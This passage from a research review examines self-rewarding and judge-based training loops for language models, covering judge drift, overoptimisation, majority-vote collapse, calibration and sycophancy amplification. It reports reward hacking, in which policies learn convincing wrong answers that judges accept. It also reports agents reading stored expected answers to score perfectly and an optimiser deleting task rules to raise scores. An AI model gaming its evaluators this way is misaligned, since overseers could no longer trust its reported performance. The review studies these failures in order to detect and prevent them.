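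A more generous judge can be more accurate on some answers. *JET* (2026) uses a judge to guide revisions to programs for AI agents, and the judge evolves too. On partly completed tasks, the evolved judge predicted the true reward with about a quarter less error than a judge with a fixed rubric, mainly because it underestimated partial progress less. On complete failures, the fixed-rubric judge was more accurate, which an average over all tasks could hide.

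### Agreement with people and with GPT-4

Meta-Rewarding also tested its judge against human rankings of human-written answers. In a second test, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers by the original Llama model, and GPT-4 compared the two. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human rankings and with GPT-4, counting ties as half.

| Stage | Meta-Rewarding: people | Meta-Rewarding: GPT-4 | No meta-judge: people | No meta-judge: GPT-4 |
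|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.81% | 55.80% | 62.81% | 55.80% |
| After the judging examples | 63.20% | 61.66% | 63.20% | 61.66% |
| Round 1 | 57.73% | 60.06% | 63.04% | 55.17% |
| Round 2 | 66.64% | 61.57% | 64.14% | 54.89% |
| Round 3 | 63.35% | 63.43% | 60.23% | 61.13% |
| Round 4 | 62.96% | 64.50% | 61.48% | 64.44% |

The judge's agreement with people fell by more than 5 points in the first round, rose by almost 9 in the second, and ended at about the original model's level. The paper's conclusion nonetheless reports a significant improvement in the judge's correlation with people. The researchers think the gain faded because the model's answers grew less like the human-written ones in the test. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the drop in the first round, when the judge was already receiving special training.

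Agreement with GPT-4 rose more steadily. But by the fourth round, the judge without special training had caught up with the Meta-Rewarding judge on this test. On the pairs that GPT-4 had chosen, the Meta-Rewarding judge still led by 57.44% to 52.97%, a difference of seven or eight pairs. Agreement with GPT-4 is also an imperfect standard, because a judge could agree with GPT-4 more often by picking up its biases.

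The policy improved throughout. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.47% before the first round to 39.44% after the fourth, versus 35.49% in the run without a meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. A loop can therefore produce better answers, at least as rated by GPT-4, while its judge drifts. The judge only has to pick a fairly good answer and a fairly bad one out of seven, which it can do even if its scores are much too high.

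### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

Meta-Rewarding controls length when it selects the answer pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt. An answer can be the winner if its score $S$ is close enough to the top:

$$S \ge S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

The shortest answer that meets this condition wins. The loser is the longest answer within the same distance of the bottom score. Setting $\rho$ to 0 turns the correction off.

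In the earlier basil example, answer B scored 4.67, the shorter answer A scored 3.67, and the worst answer, C, scored 1.33. With $\rho = 0.32$, any answer that scores at least 3.60 can be chosen. A qualifies and is a quarter as long as B, so the training pair becomes A preferred over C.

The researchers set $\rho$ to 0 in the first round and excluded pairs whose winner had more than 2,500 characters. They raised $\rho$ to 0.32 for the next two rounds and to 0.4 for the last. The average answer had 1,943 characters before the first round and 2,003 after the fourth, so this loop avoided the growth in length seen in Yuan and colleagues' run.

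The length control may be only partly responsible for limiting the length of the answers. In the run without a meta-judge, $\rho$ was 0 for the first three rounds, yet the average length stayed between 1,940 and 1,983 characters. Lu and colleagues had also found that the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed about the same length under repeated DPO.

The fourth round suggests that training the judge strengthened the bias towards longer answers. With $\rho = 0.3$, answers in the run without a meta-judge shrank from 1,967 characters to 1,806, while those in the Meta-Rewarding run grew from 2,064 to 2,127. The Meta-Rewarding run needed the stronger setting of 0.4 to bring its answers back to about 2,000 characters. The two runs also had different policies, so the judge may not be the only cause.

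Replacing the judge with a larger outside model did not help. When the researchers used Starling-RM-34B to choose the answer pairs in the first round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.63%, compared with 27.85% for self-judging. They suspect that Starling's preference for longer answers caused the lower rate. In Liu and colleagues' work, answers had grown to about 5,600 characters with the same reward model.

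### Comparing a judge with its predecessor

Wang and colleagues look for unreliable labels by comparing each judge's rankings with those of the previous round's judge. They reason that when two answers are about equally good, the model's preference will tend to flip between rounds. Their method, CREAM, trains with less confidence in the labels when successive rankings disagree.

In each round, the current model writes five answers to every prompt and ranks them by its implicit reward, measured against the original model. The previous model ranks the same answers. The *consistency rate* $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both rankings put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on eight of them, the rate for that prompt is 0.8. Two unrelated rankings would give a rate of about 0.5.

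The highest- and lowest-ranked answers then form a preference pair with a softened label. If $\ell(x,y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss, the new loss is

$$\ell_C = C\,\ell(x,y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell(x,y_l,y_w)$$

The second term swaps the winner and loser. At $C = 1$ the loss is ordinary DPO, and at $C = 0.5$ the model learns to treat the two answers as equal. Wang and colleagues prove that softening the labels has the same effect as adding a term to the loss that pulls every preference towards 50–50.

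With ordinary labels, the ideal gap in implicit reward between winner and loser is infinite. With softened labels it is $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$, which is 2.4 at $C = 0.92$. This limit is still loose, because with $\beta = 0.1$ it lets the winner become about 40 billion times as probable relative to the loser as it was under the reference model. In practice, softening has more effect by shrinking the updates than by limiting the gap. At the start of training, $C = 0.92$ makes each update 16% smaller.

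CREAM calculates one value of $C$ for the whole round, so it softens reliable and unreliable labels by the same amount. This differs from the paper's description, which says CREAM focuses on pairs that the two models rank consistently.

In the first round, the previous model is the original model, whose implicit reward is zero for every answer, so Wang and colleagues rank the answers by their log-probability under that model instead. The current model's implicit reward subtracts the same log-probability, so the two rankings tend to disagree. The average consistency in this round was 0.39. At that value, the formula gives the swapped label more weight than the original one and trains the model slightly against its own ranking. Wang and colleagues consider 0.39 acceptable. In the later rounds, consistency stayed between 0.81 and 0.92.

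### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues also prove that a basic version of the loop, without softened labels, converges. In each round, the model first chooses the labels that give the lowest loss for its current weights, and training then finds the weights that give the lowest loss for those labels. Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss cannot fall below zero, so it must approach some limit.

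Like the earlier results on sharpening, this theorem doesn't show that the labels are right, since a confidently wrong model also has a loss near zero. The loss can also settle while the model's weights or preferences keep changing. The proof compares losses as if every round used the same answers, but the loop samples new ones from the latest model each time, so the loss could go up again.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

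Wang and colleagues tested CREAM on a Llama 2 and a Llama 3 model, each with about 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers, four multiple-choice and one of school mathematics. The training prompts included questions from these benchmarks, without the answers. The table gives average accuracy, which was 49.35% for Llama 2 and 80.24% for Llama 3 before the first self-judged round.

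| Source of the labels | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own implicit reward | 48.00% | 40.08% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| The same, with an added penalty for drift | 48.40% | 48.08% | 81.03% | 81.81% |
| The same, softened by a value set by hand | 48.22% | 49.95% | 80.89% | 81.29% |
| CREAM | 48.83% | 50.51% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
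| An outside reward model and the answer labels | 58.86% | 59.35% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

Plain self-rewarding training lowered Llama 2's score by more than 9 points in two rounds but hardly changed Llama 3's. Any one of the three restraints prevented most of Llama 2's drop. The consistency rate itself added little on Llama 2, where CREAM finished only half a point above the version softened by hand, but on Llama 3 the advantage was about 2 points. The outside labels helped Llama 2 far more, adding about 10 points in the first round alone.

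Llama 3's average accuracy was stable at first under plain self-rewarding training, but it fell to 79.32% after the third round, 75.55% after the fourth and 68.59% after the fifth. With CREAM, it peaked at 83.65% in the third round and was still 82.73% after the fifth. The first two rounds of plain training, as many as Yuan and colleagues ran in their main experiment, showed almost no sign of the later fall.

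Wang and colleagues attribute such declines to accumulating bias, but their own consistency figures suggest that unstable labels are at least partly responsible. In the plain Llama 3 run, the models after the first and second rounds ranked only 46% of answer pairs the same way, slightly less than chance. If one fixed bias had been growing steadily, successive models should have agreed more often than that.

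### Consistent errors

Comparing a judge with its predecessor cannot reveal an error that both make. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, its ranking is the same in every round, so $C$ is 1 and CREAM does not soften the labels. Training on those labels also makes the next model more likely to repeat the ranking, so a high consistency rate may partly result from the training itself.

The tests of ranking accuracy suggest that shared errors were common. CREAM's judge ranked answer pairs more accurately than the plain one, but its accuracy was at most 70%. Successive models agreed on 92% of pairs. If each model were wrong on 30% of pairs and they disagreed on 8%, they would both be wrong on 26%. This is only a rough estimate, because the accuracy and agreement figures come from different sets of answers.

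Wang and colleagues also tried an outside reward model for the consistency check, while the model being trained still chose its own winners and losers. After one round, Llama 2's average accuracy was 50.2% with the outside check and 48.8% with the original model as the check. For Llama 3, the two averages were almost equal. An outside model's judgments can differ where successive versions of one model share an error, which may be why the outside check helped the weaker model more.

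Zhou and colleagues instead train a model's prompted judge and its implicit reward to agree with each other. In their three-round comparison, the prompted judge alone brought only limited gains, and the implicit reward did better. Both judges are part of the same model, so they can share errors, just as successive versions of a model can.

### A judge with fresh outside labels

In repeated RLHF, developers retrain the judge every round on new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how this affects *overoptimisation*, in which the judge's scores keep rising after the true quality of the policy's answers has stopped improving.

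The researchers used small models so they could repeat each setup, usually with eight random seeds. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the judge was a separate reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human annotators, and its scores counted as true quality. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the large model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new judge from the same starting checkpoint. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy against that judge.

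In the most reliable setup, the researchers trained the judge on the labels from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original version each time. The gap between the judge's scores and the true scores narrowed over the rounds, but only slightly after the third. In the first round, policies that moved very far from the original ended up with negative true scores, but by the fourth, policies that moved just as far still had positive ones.

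Some overoptimisation remained in every setup. Even in the fourth round, the judge's scores matched the true scores less closely once the policy had moved far from the answers in the judge's training data. Because the true scores also came from a model, any bias it had toward length or flattery would count as true quality in these results.

When the researchers continued training from the last policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimised again in the second round. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the judge was still receiving new outside labels. Starting each round from a blend of the last policy and that policy's own starting point worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. The loops of Yuan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* all continue from the last model, so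 even a sudden improvement in their judges might not undo what the policy had learned in earlier rounds.

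## Training runs checked against answer keys

When a judge approves more of a policy's answers after training, either the answers have improved or the policy has learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. In mathematics, researchers can distinguish the two by using an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge sees. They measure the *judge-truth gap*, which is the difference between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct.

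Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $p$ the share that the judge accepts, $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{gap} = p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

The judge can overstate the policy's accuracy, $a$, only by marking wrong answers as correct, so the overstatement cannot exceed $1-a$. That limit is 10 percentage points when the policy is right 90% of the time and 80 points when it is right 20% of the time.

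### More approval, same accuracy

Zhou measured this gap in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. In each round of the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on the question, the working and the final answer. Answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as accepted, and each preference pair for DPO consisted of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and required a fixed answer format, which kept accuracy near 20% and left room for a large gap.

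On 1,319 test questions, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three random seeds. The share of correct answers was 20.9% before and 20.2% afterwards. The gap between the share accepted and the share correct grew from 51 points to 74, out of a possible 80.

To see whether the answers had changed, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The policy's errors had therefore become more convincing, whether or not training had also made the judge more lenient. The later wrong answers that the judge accepted were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so length does not explain the increase.

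In the control run, which used labels from the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap changed by less than 1 point. So the inflation came from the judge's labels rather than from DPO alone.

Zhou also ran the loop for five rounds. The judge's acceptance rate climbed to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy hardly changed. This looks like an early jump rather than cumulative growth, but a rate of 90% leaves little room for further increases.

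The gap was much smaller when the model was allowed to reason. In a run with one seed, the model started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the model gave few wrong answers. The gap can therefore be small even when the judge is poor at spotting mistakes.

### Five runs with Gemma

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 test questions per seed. In the first three runs, a Qwen3 4B model also judged the wrong answers. The table gives each measurement before and after training.

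| Seed | Answers Gemma accepted | Correct answers | Wrong answers Qwen accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 61.7% |
| 1 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 63.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 34.5% → 31.0% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% | not tested |
| 4 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% | not tested |

Approval rose sharply in three runs and did not rise in the other two, although the runs differed only in their random choices. A developer who ran the loop once could easily have concluded either that it was safe or that it always fails.

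In the three inflated runs, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. The Qwen policy's convincing errors had become shorter, so the two policies did not rely on the same surface feature.

### Other judges accept the same errors

Judges from other model families also accepted more of the policy's mistakes after training, so a judge's preference for its own text may not fully explain why it accepts its own policy's mistakes. The table shows the share of the Qwen policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted, for one seed.

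| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (same model as the policy) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

A panel helps less than its size suggests because its members tend to make the same mistakes. If the three judges in the last row had erred independently, about 497 of the later wrong answers would have passed all of them, but 581 did. Zhou argues that each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that becomes more plausible becomes more convincing to the whole panel.

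Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was not used in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Judge ability and the gap to the policy

A better judge might solve the problem even if more judges do not. A judge could be better in absolute terms or only relative to the policy it judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of different ability against the same judges to try to separate the two.

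Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using a judge's score as the reward. Every judge was a separate, frozen model that saw a GSM8K problem and a proposed solution and answered yes or no. Each policy trained against four judges, and Wang added three more for the smaller policy and one for the larger, which made 12 policy-judge combinations and 42 runs.

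Before any training, Wang measured a judge's ability as the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The capability gap compares this probability with the policy's accuracy, with both expressed as log-odds. To measure how deeply a policy exploited its judge, Wang took the wrong answers that the judge would originally have rejected and calculated the share it now accepted.

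Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when trained with the answer key as the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the judges may be due to the short training rather than the judging.

Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang checked four of them and found that this was mostly sharpening, in which a policy produces its usual best answer more often but barely changes which answers it favours. With the larger policy and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy rose by 23 points when the policy sampled at random, but by a statistically insignificant 3.5 points when it chose the most probable token at each step.

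The judge's absolute ability seems to explain the results better than the capability gap between judge and policy. Across the 12 combinations, the final depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge ability and −0.30 with the gap, and only the first was clearly different from zero. In one planned comparison, the smaller policy had a wider gap to its judge than the larger policy did, but it reached the halfway mark sooner, after about 26 training steps rather than 90. If the gap were the explanation, the smaller policy should have taken longer. But Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally, since judge ability is part of the gap.

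A judge's size was a poor predictor of how much the policy exploited it. With the smaller policy, exploitation levelled off at 37% for Qwen2.5, 67% for Llama 3.1 and 85% for OLMo 2, although all three judges had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The judges were frozen and separate from the policy, so all of the inflation came from changes in the policy. This shows that a gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can develop without self-judging. The combination closest to self-judging paired the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size and family. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99% while the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. A judge only as capable as the policy seems to offer little protection against this inflation.

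The study cannot show what happens when training also changes the judge. If the judge's absolute ability matters most, a loop that improves the model's judging could become safer over the rounds, as Yuan and colleagues hoped. If the judge's scores drift upwards instead, as in Meta-Rewarding, the judge's leniency would add to the effect of the policy's exploitation.

### Solving the problem before judging it

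Zhou reduced the share of wrong answers the same judge accepted to 1.2% by making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain had little effect, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

Zhou calls the effect of the visible answer on the judge *anchoring* and a reward that avoids it *de-anchored*. In the strictest version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepts that answer only if the two match exactly. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 7%, and it accepted roughly 1% of wrong answers.

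Blind solving prevented the inflation when used as a training reward. In three Qwen runs, the reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three Gemma runs, where a separate Qwen3 4B model did the solving, the acceptance rate stayed within half a percentage point of true accuracy. But accuracy did not reliably improve. In the Gemma runs, it started at 24.2% and ended at 21.1%, 25.8% and 23.1%.

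The comparison probably overstates the effect of anchoring. In the Gemma experiment, the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens while the ordinary judge had 256, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

The judge also has to be able to solve the problem for solving first to help. In an experiment without training, Zhou had several Qwen3 models choose among 16 programs per task and checked the chosen programs with hidden tests. When the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, its judge-truth gap fell from 38 to 23 points. Doing the same raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong.

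This is a serious limitation for self-judging. In Zhou's main runs, the judge could reason and the policy could not, so the solver was far more accurate than the policy it checked. Suppose instead that both work under the same conditions, and that the model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the right answer 40%. A blind solver will accept that wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one only 40%, so training will favour the mistake.

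### Long training on agreement

Rewarding a match between two attempts by the same model is similar to rewarding the majority answer among many. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studied long runs of reinforcement learning on majority votes, with each new set of votes coming from the latest model. At first, both reasoning and the quality of the votes improved, which led to further improvement. With prolonged training, the models learned to maximise agreement itself, and their performance collapsed suddenly and completely.

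*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the same wrong final answer to two unrelated questions after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. It received full reward for both because all its samples agreed. Its working still contained the correct answers, so it had not lost the ability to solve these problems.

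In milder cases, accuracy stops improving. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems, using either majority votes or an answer key to judge its answers. Agreement among samples rose much faster with majority votes, and accuracy levelled off once agreement reached its limit, at around step 125.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, presented at ICML 2026, a small Gemma model's accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1% over three rounds of self-training. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts stayed near 78%, so the model became better at producing solutions it could already find.

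CREAM treats consistent rankings as a sign of reliable labels, but in these runs very high agreement was a warning sign. Some safeguards therefore try to counter such agreement. *RESTRAIN* penalises overconfident answers and gives less credit where the samples show little consensus. TTRL-Guard, described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. The survey notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

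### Confident mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured the errors in such rewards directly. For a group of $G$ answers to one problem, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^{\star}$ the reward the answer key would give, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward the policy's own votes would give. Their first two metrics are

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-r_i^{\star}|, \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-\tilde r_i|$$

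The first is the average size of the reward's errors. The second measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion, and it equals 1 when the two are identical. The third metric measures whether the errors favour wrong answers:

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Here FN is the total reward that correct answers should have received but did not, FP is the total reward that wrong answers received, and $a$ is the share of correct answers. If errors were equally common among correct and wrong answers, the result would be zero. A negative value means that wrong answers received too much reward.

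For example, suppose a model answers two problems ten times each and rewards the most common answer. On the first problem, nine answers are correct and one is wrong, so the vote makes no errors. On the second, seven samples share a wrong answer, two are correct and one gives a different wrong answer. The seven are wrongly rewarded and the two correct answers receive nothing, so $\rho_{\text{noise}}$ is 0.9. If only five samples had shared the wrong answer and the other three wrong answers had all differed, $\rho_{\text{noise}}$ would have been 0.7. The error is therefore larger when the model is more confident in its mistake. Since the votes are the reward, $\rho_{\text{selfbias}}$ is 1 throughout.

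For both problems together, FN/FP is 2/7 and $a/(1-a)$ is 11/9, which gives a $\rho_{\text{symbias}}$ of −0.94. The paper defines this metric for a single problem, and for the second problem alone it is +0.04. With majority votes, the excess reward for wrong answers shows up only when problems are pooled.

Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic, adding controlled errors to rewards based on the answer key, to find out which kind of error does the most harm. More errors slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding reward from correct ones. When the reward closely followed the model's majority answer, it strengthened learning where that answer was right and reinforced the mistake where it was wrong.

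Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), uses two policies by default and pools their answers. Each policy trains on different questions, so that they do not become too similar, and the researchers merge them into one model at the end. An answer's reward is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\bar p + \alpha\,h$$

where $\bar p$ is the answer's average share of the votes, $h$ is 1 for the pooled majority answer and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ is the ensemble's confidence in that majority.

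Suppose the first policy gives a wrong answer in six of eight attempts and the right one in two, while the second gives the same wrong answer once and the right one seven times. A majority vote over the first policy's answers alone would reward the wrong one. When the two policies' answers are pooled, the right one gets 56% of the vote. If $\alpha$ is also 0.56, the right answer gets a reward of about 0.81 and the wrong one about 0.19. The full method also adjusts $\alpha$ for the probability each policy assigns to its own tokens. Pooling does not help if both policies favour the same wrong answer.

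The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, averaged over six competition-style benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Model acting as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
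| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |

The run with a model as judge cut accuracy almost in half. It is the closest to Yuan and colleagues' loop, although it used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. RLER came within 1.4 points of training with the answer key. The paper reports RLER's advantage over the best earlier method as 6.2%, a relative figure equal to 2.2 points.

In the last column, however, every method without the answer key, including RLER, reduced the share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts. The trained models became more reliable on some problems but lost the ability to solve others.

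RLER also leaves many errors uncorrected. It trains on a selection of the pooled answers meant to filter out confident mistakes. When the pooled majority was wrong, the selection lowered the average reward error from 65.5% to 50.5%, but it still kept 11.3 answers per problem, almost as many as the 12.0 it kept when the majority was right.

### A calibrated judge

Some judges without an answer key do not overstate accuracy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against a judge whose scores they had adjusted to work as probabilities, so about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct.

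Their judge is a frozen model built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen backbone. It reads a problem and an answer and gives a probability $q$ that the final answer is correct, averaged over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". Agnihotri and Kapoor then convert this into the reward

$$r = \sigma\!\left(1.036\,\log\frac{q}{1-q} - 0.556\right)$$

The two numbers were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The labels come from an outside answer key, but the method uses them only once, before training.

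Over 100 training steps on mathematics problems, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key raised it to 76.9%, and training on random rewards raised it to only 72.8%.

Calibration may not be the main reason for this success. In a second run, the researchers used the same backbone as an ordinary judge. They read its probabilities for the two option letters and calibrated them on the same labels. Its average reward also stayed 9 to 13 points below true accuracy, and its policy reached 75.5%, not significantly different from 76.8%. Both judges were about 15 times the size of the policy, and the policy was already right most of the time, so it had fewer mistakes to exploit than Zhou's policy did.

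An average can also hide errors, because low rewards for correct answers can cancel high rewards for wrong ones. The evidence is limited to one policy with one seed and comes from researchers at the company that built the judge.

The judge's calibration failed on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems it usually got wrong, the judge's average estimated probability that an answer was correct was 0.28, while true accuracy was 0.17. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout training, so the gap came from calibration that fit hard problems poorly, not from the policy increasingly exploiting the judge. They suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers. A self-rewarding loop would probably need fresh labels more than once, because its judge and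 its mix of right and wrong answers both change over the rounds.

### When the answers leak or the key is wrong

An answer key is a useful check only if the model cannot read it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running AI agents, mostly for reviewing contracts, while an optimiser rewrote their instructions and kept versions that scored well. The model's weights did not change, so these were not self-rewarding training runs, but the loop similarly selected for high scores.

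The agents scored 100% on one set of 47 cases, but they had been able to read stored results that contained the expected answers. Without that access, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi noticed the problem because the agents had passed a case with a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

In another task, a judge compared the agent's reasons with a reference explanation. The optimiser found wording that the judge preferred, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though the agent got no better at finding defects. Most of these figures come from single runs on small sets of cases.

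Wahi revised the rubric for a judge of code quality four times, but the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores did not improve. Agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge had to give its reasons before its score, which resembles Zhou's result with judges that commit to an answer first. In Wahi's test, however, a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code directories.

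The reference answers can be wrong too. In one case, a data-processing error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the faulty label and counted the report as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the task.

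## Flattery: preference studies and deployed systems

No published study seems to have measured sycophancy after each round of self-rewarding training. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* repeats self-judged training to reduce sycophancy, so it doesn't show what happens when developers don't try to correct the bias. The evidence on whether flattery grows over rounds, as answer length can, is therefore indirect.

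*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) comes closest to showing how flattery changes over time. It follows 40 runs of GRPO over 1,000 training steps. Half of the runs emphasised a value, such as mentorship, and half suppressed one. Each answer got a score from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). The two groups diverged during training. At the end, 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value scored above a neutral baseline of 2.61, and all 20 that suppressed one scored below it. The differences were small, though, and for 38 of the 40 runs the confidence interval overlapped the baseline's. The runs used continuous reinforcement learning, without rounds of self-judging.

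### How a small preference for agreement grows

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and 20% of the policy's answers agree with it. The corrections are better, but agreement is more pleasant to read, and people choose the agreeing answer in 52% of comparisons. Repeated training amplifies this small preference, as it does the small bonus for long answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a frozen judge and the previous round's model as the reference, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 36% after one ideal round and 73% after three.

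Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for one ideal round. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers under the reference model. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over the reference model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. (Shapira and colleagues write the penalty weight as $1/\beta$; the formula here keeps the earlier convention.) Agreement with the false belief spreads whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two kinds of answer.

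Under stronger training, a few highly rewarded answers can matter more than the average reward. Suppose every correction earns 0, 95% of agreeing answers earn −0.1, and the other 5% earn 1. Agreement earns less on average, so a slight update reduces it. But at $\beta = 0.1$, $m_1$ is about 1,100 and $m_0$ is 1, so an ideal round makes nearly every answer agree.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a policy that rarely endorses false beliefs, so it has little sycophancy to amplify. Sampling has a similar effect in a self-rewarding loop. Yuan and colleagues drew four answers per prompt. A policy that agrees 20% of the time would produce both agreeing and non-agreeing answers on 59% of prompts, but one that agrees 1% of the time would do so on only 4%. Sycophancy could therefore grow slowly at first and speed up once the judge has more agreeing answers to choose from.

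Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward's bias back to the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement earns a higher average reward than correction if the log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, are above zero. Agreement can therefore be favoured in most pairs and still earn less on average. For example, if agreeing answers win 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11, and the reward favours corrections.

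### What people and reward models prefer

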